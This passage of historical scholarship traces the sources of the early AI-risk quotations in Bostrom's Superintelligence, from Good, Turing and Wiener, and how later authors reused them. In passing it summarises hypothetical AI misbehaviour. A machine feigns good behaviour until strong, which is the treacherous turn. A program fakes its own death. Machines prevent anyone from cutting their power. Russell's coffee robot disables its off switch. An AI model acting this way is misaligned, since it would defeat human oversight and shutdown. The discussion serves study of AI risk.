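Bostrom cites Vinge, Kurzweil and Chalmers, but not as sources for the quotations. In note 4, he cites Vinge and Kurzweil as the people who made the singularity popular. In chapter 2, he cites Chalmers as a source for the argument that engineers should be able to repeat what evolution did. For the quotations, he cites Good and Ulam directly. Writers normally cite the original even if they first saw a quotation in someone else's essay, so the notes can't show which copy he used.

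Bostrom uses Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", differently. He cites it in note 12, right after his sentence about the pioneers giving "no lip service" to safety. The "cf." before the reference suggests that he is pointing to a similar complaint, not borrowing a quotation.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had organised a conference with Bostrom in 2012, makes a much larger claim about Yudkowsky in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015). He says that nearly all the core ideas in Bostrom's book had appeared earlier, or at the same time, in Yudkowsky's writing. He compares Bostrom to Chalmers, who had given a rigorous philosophical form to arguments that Vinge and Kurzweil had made more casually. Goertzel admits that this is a little unfair to Bostrom, who added many detailed ideas of his own. But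 his claim is about arguments, and someone can take an argument from Yudkowsky and find the historical quotations to go with it elsewhere.

### What Bostrom had already written

Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence for more than fifteen years, so he could also draw on his own papers. They show which early figures he was using at each stage.

Bostrom doesn't name Good, Turing or Wiener in the text of *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He makes Good's argument in his own words and adds that AIs would keep getting smarter to some extent even without new software. If processors doubled in speed every eighteen months, a human-level AI would think twice as fast after the first upgrade, and after a few more it would be superintelligent in at least a weak sense.

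The paper includes a short history of AI but no criticism of anyone's attitude to risk. Bostrom attributes the stagnation of the 1970s and 1980s to hardware about as powerful as an insect's brain, and concludes that AI was harder than "some of the early pioneers" might have thought.

Five years later, Bostrom (2003) still did not name Good when he wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that superintelligence "may be the last invention humans ever need to make", which is very close to Good's most famous line. The references include Vinge's essay but nothing by Good, Turing or Wiener. Bostrom may have remembered the line from Vinge, or people interested in the subject may have repeated it so often that it no longer seemed to need a source.

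The 2003 paper also helps to explain one of the references in note 11. In the paper, Bostrom suggests that people could ask a superintelligence to estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. This is an early version of indirect normativity, which he later says Good's 1982 article foreshadowed. Since Bostrom had the idea by 2003 and did not mention Good, he probably discovered the 1982 article afterwards and added it to the book as a precedent.

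The next paper, Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), includes all the familiar names except Wiener's. It describes the roots of the movement to extend human abilities through technology. In the part about AI, Bostrom introduces Turing's 1950 test, then quotes Ulam on von Neumann, Good on the intelligence explosion, and Vinge's prediction that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

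Vinge's essay contains the last three of these, and Bostrom calls it influential. The simplest explanation of how he came to put them together is that he found them there. But nothing in the wording of his quotations from Ulam and Good proves that he copied them from Vinge, and he could have checked both against the originals.

Several things changed between the 2005 article and the book:

- In 2005, Bostrom wrote that Good's passage was where the hypothesis was "first clearly stated". In 2014, Good "might have been the first". Muehlhauser had drawn attention to Good's 1959 report in the meantime, but ordinary caution would explain the change just as well.
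- The 2005 quotation stops at "need ever make". In the book it continues to the condition that the machine be docile. Bostrom didn't need a new source for this, because Vinge's quotation includes the condition. It simply mattered more in a book about control than in a history of transhumanism.
- Ulam's remark moved from the main text to an endnote, and its opening changed from "One conversation centered" to "Our conversation centred".
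- In 2005, the early AI researchers were only "overoptimistic" about dates. The complaint that they ignored the risks is new in the book, and Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, which Bostrom cites for it, falls between the two.

The changes to Ulam's words show that Bostrom didn't just paste the quotation from his old article. One change is the British spelling "centred", and the Wiener quotation also has a British spelling, "colourful". Somebody typing or editing the notes probably introduced both, so "colourful" is weaker evidence of where Bostrom found Wiener's sentence.

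### The rediscovery of Good's 1970 article

Good's "Some future social repercussions of computers" was easy to miss because it appeared in the first volume of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies* and covered many subjects besides the ultraintelligent machine. According to its abstract, Good sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of which had not yet arrived, and mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace" based on computerised cooperation between countries.

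The article attracted some attention at the time because Good let slip a few details of his secret wartime work with Turing, but his warning about machines attracted much less. About four decades later, people interested in AI risk were asking each other online for a copy of the article, which was behind the journal's paywall. One of them thought it odd that a chapter due out in 2012 would be the first publication to cite the article for Good's remarks on machine superintelligence.

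That chapter was "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", by Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon. Muehlhauser announced it in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'* while it was under review for a Springer volume, *The Singularity Hypothesis*. A preprint was online by 31 March 2012, the day he posted his timeline under the username lukeprog. The timeline has three long quotations from Good's 1970 article.

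A third text from the same small group, Muehlhauser and Helm's *The Singularity and Machine Ethics* (2012), also cites Good's 1970 article in its opening sentence, along with his texts of 1959 and 1965. It isn't clear who found the 1970 article. Muehlhauser told a critic of the timeline that research and editing assistants had done most of the work on his last two posts, so one of them could have found it.

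For about forty years, hardly anyone cited the article on this subject. Then three texts from Muehlhauser's circle cited it in a single year, and two years later Bostrom, who knew the group well, cited it in note 11 of Superintelligence. He could have found the article on his own, perhaps by looking through a list of Good's publications, but a tip from the group is much more likely.

Bostrom, or someone helping him, seems to have looked at more than the timeline. He writes that Good called for an association "to deal with the dangers". In the sentence that lukeprog quotes, Good wants an association "for considering it", where "it" is the prospect of an ultraintelligent machine. The abstract of the article has "an association for dealing with the dangers", which is much closer to Bostrom's wording. The phrase is too ordinary to prove anything, but it is consistent with Bostrom hearing about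 the article from the group and then looking it up, or at least reading the abstract.

### The timeline and the chapter compared

The timeline includes three of the five references in note 11: Good's articles of 1970 and 1982 and Minsky's 1984 epilogue. It does not include Wiener's paper or McCorduck's interview with Fredkin. The table compares the timeline with the text and notes of chapter 1, leaving out most of the timeline's fiction.

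| Early text | Timeline, 2012 | Chapter 1, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Quotation | No |
| Von Neumann on automata, 1948 and 1949 | Quotations | No |
| Turing, 1951 | Quotation | No |
| Ulam on von Neumann, 1958 | No | Quotation in note 2 |
| Good, 1959 | Quotation | No |
| Wiener, 1960 | No | Quotation in note 11 |
| Good, 1965 | Reference only | Quotation in the main text |
| Cade, 1966 | Quotation | No |
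| Good, 1970 | Quotations | Short description in note 11 |
| Lukasiewicz, 1974 | Quotation | No |
| Fredkin, 1979 | No | Mention in note 11 |
| Good, 1982 | Quotation | Short description in note 11 |
| Minsky, 1984 | Reference only | Mention in note 11 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Quotation | Reference in note 4 |

Different aims explain many of the gaps. Muehlhauser wanted the first appearance of each new idea, whoever had it. Bostrom wanted exceptions to a claim about the AI pioneers, so he had no use for Butler, a Victorian novelist, or Cade, who didn't work in AI. He also had no particular reason to include Julius Lukasiewicz, who in 1974 mostly reworked Good's sentence about human survival and added that the machine might instead make people redundant.

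The same difference may explain why Wiener is missing from the timeline. Muehlhauser credits Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", in which robots ordered to protect people take over every part of their lives, with first presenting an idea much like Wiener's. By that standard, Wiener was thirteen years too late to be first. Muehlhauser also calls the timeline incomplete and says it builds on an earlier post about the history of AI risk, so his team may well have known about Wiener.

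It is harder to explain why Bostrom left out Turing's 1951 talk and Good's 1959 report. Both contain clear warnings that would have been ideal for note 11, and Good's report is eleven years older than the article Bostrom cites. The timeline lists both quotations before Good's 1970 article, so anyone consulting it while writing the note would have come across them.

This is good evidence that Bostrom did not simply copy the timeline. He may have seen only Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter, or received a few references by email or in comments on his manuscript. He may also have read the timeline, remembered some of it, and never gone back to it.

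The reference to Good's 1982 article is ambiguous evidence. The article is another obscure text, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom both pick out the same point from it, that people might build the machine first and get its help with ethics. That makes a connection more likely. But Bostrom had proposed something similar in 2003, so the point was bound to interest him, and he could have chosen it on his own.

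lukeprog's timeline lists Minsky's epilogue only as further reading on how a machine can follow its instructions with terrible results. Bostrom writes that Minsky discussed "many of the key worries", which is true of the epilogue, but he couldn't have learned it from the timeline. He or an assistant had probably read the epilogue, or someone who had read it told him about it.

### Influence in both directions

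The timeline can't be treated purely as a source for the book, because Muehlhauser was already looking in old texts for early examples of ideas that Bostrom had named. He cites *Superintelligence* as "forthcoming" for two of its terms. *Perverse instantiation* means that a machine achieves its goal in a way its makers never wanted, and Muehlhauser found an example in Williamson's story. A *treacherous turn* happens when a machine behaves well while it is weak and then acts against people once it is strong enough. He found an example of this in *The Adolescence of P-1*, a 1977 novel about an intelligent computer program that fakes its own death.

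People around Muehlhauser had known about the book for some time. One commenter on the timeline recalled a 2011 workshop about it, which he had joined at Salamon's suggestion. So Muehlhauser could in principle have got the reference to Good's 1970 article from Bostrom. This seems less likely, given the remark that Muehlhauser and Salamon would be the first to cite the article, but the remark was about publications, and an unpublished draft wouldn't have counted.

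Bostrom had plenty of time to add references after the timeline appeared. His comparison with the fastest supercomputer of September 2013 shows that he was still revising eighteen months later. Muehlhauser, who was following the schedule closely, was 75% confident in May 2013 that the book would come out between October 2013 and April 2014. By September he had moved the range to between March 2014 and June 2015, and he mostly blamed the publisher for the delay.

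The acknowledgements confirm that these contacts were close. Bostrom thanks Yudkowsky, Salamon and Chalmers for discussions, Muehlhauser for especially detailed comments, and Carl Shulman, with whom he had written a paper, for both. He and Yudkowsky had also written *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a Cambridge handbook chapter on questions ranging from the safety of near-future systems to the moral status of machines. He does not thank Vinge, Kurzweil, McCorduck or Nilsson, so the acknowledgements give no sign that they helped him in person.

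Bostrom describes the writing process as permeable, with ideas leaking out of the manuscript and others coming in. He acknowledges that he tried to be "somewhat diligent" with citations but had too many influences to document them all. If a friend suggested a reference in a comment on a draft, the endnotes would not normally mention the suggestion, and nobody would expect them to.

Some of the exchange is also very hard to recover. From 1991 many people with these interests, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, discussed them on the extropians mailing list, named after a branch of the transhumanist movement. Muehlhauser believed that the posts from before 1998 were private by agreement. When a reader noticed that the archive he had shared went back to 1996, he conceded he had probably got the year wrong. Anyone on the list could have posted a sentence by Good or Wiener years before a published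 paper quoted it.

Wiener's sentence could have come to Bostrom in that way, or in a comment from one of the many people he thanks. He may also simply have read the paper. *Science* is in most university libraries, and a philosopher writing about the dangers of machines would have found it hard to ignore Wiener's title, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation".

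## What did reviewers and journalists take from the chapter?

Most early reviewers took almost nothing from the chapter's history. They wrote about whether superintelligent machines would be dangerous and whether people could control them. Two writers quoted Good, but neither printed the passage exactly as Bostrom has it. Ordinary readers copied it more accurately, but some credited Good's words to Bostrom.

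### How the book found its readers

*Superintelligence* ranked seventeenth on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books for August 2014. Journalists later called it a "*Times* bestseller", which may overstate its sales, since the list was monthly and covered a single subject. The ranking was still surprising for a university press book with more than forty pages of endnotes.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, probably helped draw attention to the book. In early August 2014 he tweeted that it was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Thornhill (2016) quotes the tweet in full in *Artificial intelligence*, a profile of Bostrom for the *Financial Times*. Musk also donated $10 million for research on AI safety, and Brundage reports that $1.5 million of it was to go to a centre led by Bostrom. On 29 March 2015 Bill Gates said at a forum in China that he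 would "highly recommend" the book.

Khatchadourian (2015) wrote in *The Doomsday Invention*, a long *New Yorker* profile published on 23 November, that Bostrom had the status of a sage among Silicon Valley's leaders, and that his supporters compared the book to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 attack on pesticides. Many people probably know Bostrom only from his 2015 TED talk, since one copy of its page shows 4,632,705 views.

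### Reviews without the precursors

The *Financial Times*, the *Guardian* and the *Economist* all reviewed the book within about five weeks of its British publication. Clive Cookson of the *Financial Times* found some of the language opaque but was convinced by the case for preparing early. The *Economist*'s reviewer considered the book valuable even though Bostrom had to spend much of it on speculation. In the *Guardian*, Caspar Henderson mentioned the failed optimism of early AI, but he dated the first disappointment to the 1960s, about a decade before the first AI winter in Bostrom's account. A popular-science blogger who reviewed the book in July 2014 repeated the story that AI is always about twenty years away.

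Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was more positive about the opening of the book. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) calls the first three chapters "very good" and the best survey of their material he has seen. But he is praising the survey of routes to superhuman intelligence, and he never mentions Good, Turing or Wiener. He uses history only to criticize Bostrom, whose account of how hard it would be to program ethics reminds him of 1960s arguments that machines could never be intelligent.

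Davis also thinks that switching off a dangerous robot would be very easy. Its builders could hide a device inside it that, on a signal, cuts the power or sets off a small grenade. Bostrom's note 11 cites the 1970 article in which Good describes how a machine might make sure nobody was left to cut the power. Davis may have had a good answer to this, but he doesn't discuss it. His review suggests that an endnote without details does little to draw readers' attention to what the cited text says.

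Brundage covers the history of AI in one sentence. He discusses the intelligence explosion at length without naming Good, and attributes doubts about it to people who were active in the debate in 2014. He probably did not omit Good out of ignorance, because he knew of Barrat's book, which has a lot about Good. As an academic reviewer, he did not need to discuss a precursor to assess the argument.

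Other reviewers chose their own precursors. Issues in Science and Technology's *Machine Smart* begins with the golems of the Talmud and moves to science fiction from Isaac Asimov to Vernor Vinge. The reviewer remarks that people have "thought about this a lot". Bostrom's complaint is nearly the opposite, though it is about researchers rather than storytellers. Reason's *Ronald Bailey Wonders If Artificial Intelligence Will Destroy Humanity*, a notice of a September 2014 review, opens with the "Butlerian Jihad" in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, a revolt in which people destroyed all their thinking machines. Many readers take the name as a reference to Samuel Butler, whom Bostrom leaves out.

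Thornhill's 2016 profile used chapter 1 for its forecasts. He contrasts AlphaGo's victory that March with the expectation in 2014 that such a win would take a decade. He credits Nils Nilsson with a survey of leading researchers that gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2050. In the chapter, the 2050 date is Nilsson's personal opinion, and the combined polls give a 50% chance by 2040. The only early figure in the profile is Asimov, for his laws of robotics.

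### The ellipsis in Scientific American

The neuroscientist Christof Koch reviewed the book for *Scientific American Mind* in September 2015, under the title "When Computers Surpass Us". In the version on *Scientific American*'s website, he quotes Good's three sentences, including the condition that the machine be docile. He doesn't mention Turing, Wiener or the pioneers' neglect of risk.

Koch warmly recommends the opening chapters, so he had very likely seen the passage in chapter 1, but he doesn't say that Bostrom quotes it. He also introduces it differently, writing "Irving John Good" instead of "I. J. Good" and saying that Good was the first, where Bostrom says he "might have been the first".

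Koch's quotation also has an ellipsis after "left far behind", where Bostrom drops Good's bracketed references without marking the gap. Somebody must therefore have seen the bracket, or a copy that marked its removal. It could have been Koch, an editor checking the quotation, or an earlier writer whose version Koch used.

The ellipsis could be in the right place by accident, but that is not very likely. The passage has only two gaps between sentences, so an ellipsis placed in one of them at random would have an even chance of being in the right one. But people seldom add an ellipsis to a quotation they believe is complete.

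The dots are evidence of where Koch got the words, but not of what made him think of the passage. He may have come across it in *Superintelligence* and then looked for a better text of it. If so, he was led to Good by Bostrom's book even though he copied the quotation from elsewhere, and comparing the wordings would not reveal the book's influence.

### The New Yorker's longer history

Khatchadourian covers much of the same ground as the chapter, but with different material:

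- He quotes the Dartmouth proposal with "make machines use language", as in the original. Bostrom has an extra "that".
- He quotes Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would take control, which is not in Bostrom's chapter or its notes.
- He quotes Herbert Simon's remark about "a visible future". He adds a later one, in which Simon said people must keep the computer's goals "attuned with our own" but was not convinced this would be difficult.
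- He quotes Wiener twice, on the conflict between intelligence and subservience and on why the future would not be "a comfortable hammock". Neither sentence is the one in note 11, although the first comes from the same 1960 paper.
- He leaves out Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, but goes on for two sentences after Bostrom stops, to Good's remarks on science fiction.

The only part of this history that Khatchadourian credits to the book is a line about the AI winters, when "AI" became an "unwanted epithet" among academics and their funders. He obviously read a good deal elsewhere. The exact wording of a quotation may not show where he found it, though, because the *New Yorker*'s fact-checkers could have corrected it against the original. That would explain the missing "that" in the Dartmouth proposal, but not Turing's prediction or the additional quotations from Simon.

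Khatchadourian also places the field's neglect of AI's consequences later than Bostrom does. In his account, Turing, Simon and Wiener all thought about what powerful machines might do. The neglect began after the first AI winter, when researchers split the problem into parts such as vision and speech and questions about success came to seem "distant, even silly". He writes that the field's main professional association paid almost no attention to the ethical and social implications until it elected Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as its president in 2007. This account fits Simon and Minsky better than Bostrom's does, but it leaves out the worries that Weizenbaum and others expressed in the 1970s.

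Horvitz had known Good and remembered him as a funny man who called many of his ideas "partly baked". He told Khatchadourian it was odd to see people outside the field open up Good's article "as this Bible". He was describing the years before he organised a meeting on the subject at Asilomar in California, so Good's article had devoted readers well before Bostrom's book came out.

Five of the longer pieces compare as follows:

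| Piece | Date | Good | Turing | Wiener | Neglect of risk by the pioneers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis | October 2014 | No | No | No | No |
| Brundage | August 2015 | No | No | No | No |
| Scientific American | September 2015 | Quotation with dots | No | No | No |
| Khatchadourian | November 2015 | Quotation with two further sentences | Quotation from 1951 | Two quotations | Only among later researchers |
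| Thornhill | July 2016 | No | No | No | No |

### How Good's sentence became Bostrom's

Bostrom had been writing his own version of the "last invention" line since at least 2003, and people connected it with him well before *Superintelligence*. The World of Weird Things blog post *the last invention we would ever need…* (24 August 2010) credited him with the idea that a hyper-intelligent machine would be the final invention people would ever need.

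Bostrom's TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), strengthened the connection. About seven minutes in, he says that the train doesn't stop at Humanville Station. Some forty seconds later he says, "Machine intelligence is the last invention that humanity will ever need to make." The book follows the same order, with the train leading up to Good's passage. In the talk, Bostrom's own sentence replaces Good's, and he doesn't name Good when he says it. TED's description of the video, dated 27 April 2015, correctly quotes the sentence as Bostrom's.

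The mistake appears in TED's biography of Bostrom, which gives this line as an idea from his book: "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". These are Good's exact words from 1965, which Bostrom quotes on page 4 of the hardback. Bostrom does advance the idea, but anyone reading the biography will think he wrote the sentence. The biography mentions an honour from 2015, so TED wrote or updated it that year or later.

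Some readers went further, copying the whole passage and attributing it to Bostrom. It appears this way in one reader's notes on Bostrom, dated 1 November 2016, and in *Superintelligence Quotes*, a page of reader-shared quotations on Goodreads.

This is probably because Bostrom names Good only in the first of the two sentences that introduce the quotation. A reader who highlights just the quotation leaves out the name, and the file or website then adds the title and author of Bostrom's book. An excerpt at Bookmate, a reading service, includes both sentences and so keeps Good's name.

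The wording usually shows whether the line is Good's or Bostrom's. Good wrote "ultraintelligent" and "man need ever make", while Bostrom says "humans" or "humanity" and "ever need to make". The *Financial Times* printed "the last invention humans will ever need to make" in large type with Bostrom's name below it. The attribution is correct, because he said it to Thornhill in the interview.

### What the reading group kept

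In her September 2014 summary for the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, Katja Grace reduced the history on pages 3 to 5 to two statements: people have predicted human-level AI since the 1940s, and those who made the early predictions were often optimistic but "rarely considered" whether it would pose a risk.

Grace's version is more accurate than the chapter in one respect, because she replaces Bostrom's "no lip service" with "rarely", which leaves room for the exceptions in note 11. But she omits his other complaint, that the pioneers didn't think beyond the human level. She also omits Good and his argument, perhaps because the group was going to discuss the intelligence explosion in a later week. Her notes link to early programs such as ELIZA, so that people could see them working, but not to Good's article.

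The train metaphor made more of an impression. One commenter asked why people couldn't make the train stop at Humanville by building the first human-level machines with chips that nobody can reprogram and no wireless connection. Good's passage is a better reply to this than the metaphor, because his machine designs other machines, so making its own circuits unchangeable wouldn't be enough. People would also have to notice what the machines were building, and the commenter did suggest tracking where they gathered.

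Turing comes up in the discussion only because another commenter used him as an example to defend research on controlling AI before anyone has built it. The commenter pointed out that Turing had learned a lot about computers before any existed, but didn't mention Turing's own warnings.

### Did the book carry the quotations to its first readers?

All these writers and readers had access to the book or to Bostrom himself, so copying should be easiest to find here, and there is some in Good's case. The reader's notes and the Goodreads list credit Good's words to Bostrom's book, which is hard to explain unless the words came from it, directly or through another copy. TED's biography probably has the same origin. But these cases repeat Good's sentence without naming him, so they can't explain why he became better known. Koch does name Good, and may have done so because Bostrom did, but he or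 his editors seem to have used another text.

The evidence that writers took Turing and Wiener from the chapter is much weaker. Khatchadourian is the only one of the five writers in the table who quotes either of them. He can't have found Turing's prediction in the chapter, and he quotes different sentences of Wiener's than the chapter does. At most, note 11 could have led him to Wiener's paper.

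Five writers is a small group, and a reviewer with only a few pages has good reasons to skip the history. Still, none of the five repeated the chapter's quotation from Wiener or its verdict on the pioneers, and at least one would probably have done so if the chapter had been the usual source for all three men.

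## Where did later books and articles get their quotations of Good, Turing and Wiener?

Where the wording of a quotation gives any clue to its source, it mostly suggests a source other than Bostrom's chapter. Good's passage is the hardest to trace, because anyone could copy it from *Superintelligence* without leaving a sign of having done so. Turing's warnings are not in the chapter. Wiener's sentence is worded differently in a well-known 2019 book than in note 11.

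### A test of dependence

A later writer depends on Bostrom for a quotation if they cite *Superintelligence* as the place where they found it, or if their version shares a textual detail with Bostrom's that no earlier version has.

A detail in Bostrom's version of a quotation can identify him as a later writer's source only if no earlier version has it, and this excludes many details. For example, Bostrom drops Good's three reference numbers without marking the gap, but Vinge had done the same in 1993, so a writer who also drops them could have used Bostrom, Vinge or someone else.

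Some of Bostrom's quotations contain details of wording or spelling that help identify later copies. The most useful are the extra "that" in the Dartmouth proposal and "Our conversation centred" in Ulam's account of von Neumann. The spelling "colourful" in Wiener's sentence is weaker evidence. Good's passage has no such detail, so only an explicit citation, such as "Good (1965), quoted in Bostrom (2014)", can prove that someone copied it from Bostrom. Writers seldom give one, because it amounts to admitting that they didn't look up the original.

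The test also compares only the wording of quotations, so a writer who first heard of Good from Bostrom and then found Good's article would look independent of Bostrom. Koch may have found the article this way when writing for *Scientific American*.

### Good in two later books

The physicist Max Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* (2017) with a short story that includes Good's passage. The Omega Team, a group of researchers inside a technology company, has accepted Good's argument, so it builds Prometheus, an AI meant to be extremely good at one task, programming AI systems. The team launches it at nine on a Friday morning. Prometheus has redesigned itself once by ten, and it reaches version 5.0 by two in the afternoon and version 10.0 by nightfall.

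The story adds the early steps that Good's three sentences leave out. Prometheus begins slightly worse than its makers at programming AI, but it works so much faster that it soon overtakes them.

Tegmark prints the same three sentences as Bostrom, and they match the excerpt from *Superintelligence* at Bookmate. He gives no source for them, and he writes "Irving Good" where Bostrom has "I. J. Good". He knew Bostrom's book, because he cites it in an endnote about "mind crime", the mistreatment of conscious minds that a computer is simulating. He could therefore have taken Good's words from Bostrom, but he could equally have taken them from Vinge's essay or any website with a full copy.

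The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, quotes two sentences from Good's article that he can't have found in Bostrom's chapter 1. One is the article's opening sentence, about the survival of man. The other follows the famous passage, which Russell also quotes. In it, Good finds it curious that people so seldom make this point outside science fiction. Russell cites the 1965 article in his endnotes, though he might have used a long excerpt rather than the full text.

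Russell also omits the three reference numbers without marking the omissions with dots. A writer with a longer text than Bostrom's can therefore end up with exactly Bostrom's version of the three sentences, which is another reason not to read much into Tegmark's version.

Russell quotes the Dartmouth proposal near the beginning of his book with the original wording, "make machines use language", so he didn't copy that quotation from Bostrom either.

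He acknowledges what he takes from Bostrom. He quotes *Superintelligence*'s statement that its argument doesn't depend on a breakthrough being close, and he credits Bostrom with the "hard takeoff" scenario, in which a machine's intelligence increases enormously within days or weeks. But his interest in the subject is older than the book. The 1995 first edition of his textbook with Norvig has a final section called "What If We Do Succeed?", and in November 2013 he gave a public talk on superintelligent AI at Dulwich Picture Gallery in London.

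Russell is also more critical of Good's argument than Bostrom is in chapter 1. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Russell replies that improvements might bring diminishing returns. If a machine made itself 16% more intelligent, and the improved machine managed only another 8%, the next 4%, and so on, the gains would continue for ever but never total much more than 36%. Russell sees no obvious way to prove that an explosion must happen.

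### A sentence that Turing never said

Russell quotes both of Turing's 1951 talks. His quotation from the first includes the end of the sentence about machines taking control, where Turing mentions *Erewhon*. The quotation in Muehlhauser's timeline stops just before those words, so Russell must have had a fuller text. For both talks, he refers readers to typescripts in an online Turing archive.

Russell's quotation from Turing's other talk, on the BBC, ends, "This new danger . . . is certainly something which can give us anxiety." The ellipsis marks Russell's cut between parts of two different sentences. Turing first said that the new danger was much closer than the danger from pigs or rats, then gave his estimate of a thousand years, and only then said that the danger, though remote, could give people anxiety.

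In his Gresham College lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Yorick Wilks (2019) begins and ends the Turing quotation in the same places as Russell and leaves out the same words. But he joins the two halves without an ellipsis, so his readers see an unbroken sentence that Turing never said.

Wilks gave the lecture on 14 May 2019, and Russell's book came out that October, so Wilks can't have copied the published book. Both men are unlikely to have made the same join by chance. A careless copyist could leave out the dots, but someone who had only Wilks's version wouldn't know where to add them, so Wilks, or whoever supplied his quotation, probably started from a version that had them. By then Russell had been speaking in public about superintelligent AI for more than five years, so one of his talks is a plausible source. Both men could also have taken the quotation from a third writer.

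Tegmark had quoted the BBC talk two years earlier, at the head of his chapter on the intelligence explosion. He stops at "greatly humbled" and cuts the clause about turning off the power. He may have learned of the talk from Russell, since the two had written with Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek in April 2014 about the film *Transcendence* and the risks of AI. Tegmark doesn't say where he found the quotation, and the chapter's only endnote is about a mechanical bird.

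The clause that Tegmark cuts is important to Russell, who argues that turning off the power might not work:

1. Someone gives a machine the goal of fetching coffee.
2. The machine works out that it will fail if anyone switches it off before it has finished.
3. So it has a reason to disable the switch, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

In his book, Russell treats Turing's remark as a proposed safeguard and tries to show why it would fail.

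### Why Wilks quotes Turing against Bostrom

Wilks begins with Good and Turing to present *Superintelligence* as the revival of an old idea. He takes only the phrase "ultraintelligent machine" from Good. At one point he dates Bostrom's book to 2016, so he probably read the paperback, but he must have found Turing's warning elsewhere.

Wilks also criticises Bostrom for writing about AI without discussing how researchers actually build it. He calls Bostrom's formula for the speed of an intelligence explosion "decorative rather than quantitative mathematics". The formula divides effort by difficulty, so Wilks thinks it looks a lot like Ohm's law, in which current is voltage divided by resistance, and suggests that the law may have inspired it. His criticism of the formula is fair if anyone uses it to calculate a date. Bostrom mostly uses it to identify what would speed up or slow down the process,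 and it works well enough for that.

Wilks also complains, wrongly, that Bostrom never explains why a superintelligence would keep its goals fixed, when people change theirs. Bostrom argues that a machine that wants a certain outcome has a reason to keep wanting it, because the outcome would become less likely if it stopped. A critic can still doubt that real machines would be so consistent.

According to Wilks, the AI researcher Seymour Papert thought the field should aim at normal human abilities, which he found interesting and demanding enough. Papert rejected superhuman abilities as a goal and called aiming for them the "superhuman-human fallacy". If Wilks is right, at least one leading researcher had considered going past the human level and chosen not to try, whereas Bostrom complains in chapter 1 that the pioneers mostly never considered it. But Wilks takes the remark from Minsky's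 report of Papert, so it is weak evidence until someone checks what Papert meant.

Russell uses the old warnings for nearly the opposite purpose, to answer people in the industry who had dismissed worries about AI as the fears of outsiders. A vice president at IBM, for example, told the US Congress that people who did the actual science knew better. Russell answers that nobody could plausibly call Turing, Good, Wiener and Minsky unqualified to discuss AI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI in 2015, and Russell writes that it is odd to define "Luddite" in a way that includes Turing, Wiener and Minsky.

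So writers can cite Good, Turing and Wiener to argue that Bostrom's idea is old or that it is respectable. Either aim gives them a reason to look for early quotations, whether or not they use Bostrom's book to find them.

### Wiener's sentence in Russell's book

Russell quotes Wiener's 1960 paper in the main text of *Human Compatible*, on page 10. He uses the quotation to introduce his central complaint about what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue as well as it can. He argues that if the objective is wrong and the machine is more intelligent than they are, it will achieve the objective and they will lose.

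Russell's version of the Wiener quotation differs from the one in Bostrom's note 11. Wiener wrote that people "cannot efficiently interfere" with the machine, which Bostrom copies correctly, but Russell has "cannot interfere effectively". Russell also replaces the part about the machine's speed with an ellipsis and stops at "the purpose which we really desire", leaving out the phrase "colourful imitation".

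Someone copying from note 11 would have had no reason to change "efficiently". Russell cites the paper in *Science*, but he may have quoted it from memory or taken the sentence from another copy. His endnote faintly echoes Bostrom in calling the paper "a rare exception", since Bostrom begins note 11 by calling Wiener "one exception". But Russell means an exception to the belief that all technological progress was good, while Bostrom means an exception among the AI pioneers, and the word is too common to prove that Russell took it from Bostrom.

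Russell had also found material about Wiener that is not in note 11. He says that Wiener wrote the paper after seeing Arthur Samuel's checkers program learn to play much better than Samuel did. Samuel's own program had therefore helped to cause the alarm that he answered in his reply to Wiener. Russell also quotes Wiener's book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) on how people's technical weakness had so far protected them from the full effects of their folly. Russell calls the general difficulty the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat.

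Readers of *Human Compatible* would remember Wiener as the person who first identified the book's main problem, but *Superintelligence* does not report anything he said until page 262. Russell is therefore the likelier source for a general reader. His version was available to other authors from late 2019, including Brian Christian, whose *The Alignment Problem* came out in 2020. A writer whose quotation of Wiener includes the words "interfere effectively" probably took it from Russell or from someone who had copied him.

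Other writers found Wiener without either book. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, a reprint of the Pessimists Archive essay, compares him with Yudkowsky and with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. It mentions neither Bostrom nor Russell and doesn't include the sentence about purpose. Some of its quotations come from the article that the *New York Times* turned down in 1949. Wiener ends that article by saying that people can be humble and live well with the help of machines, "or we can be arrogant and die". A draft survives in the archives of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

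The table compares the quotations in Tegmark, Wilks and Russell with chapter 1 and its endnotes.

| Writer | Text quoted | How much | In chapter 1 or its notes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 2017 | Good, 1965 | Three sentences | Yes, with the same words |
| Tegmark, 2017 | Turing's BBC talk | Two sentences, with one cut | No |
| Wilks, 2019 | Good, 1965 | The term "ultraintelligent machine" | Yes |
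| Wilks, 2019 | Turing's BBC talk | Three sentences, the last one joined from two | No |
| Russell, 2019 | Good, 1965 | The opening sentence, and the passage with one sentence more | Only the three famous sentences |
| Russell, 2019 | Turing's two talks of 1951 | A long extract from each | No |
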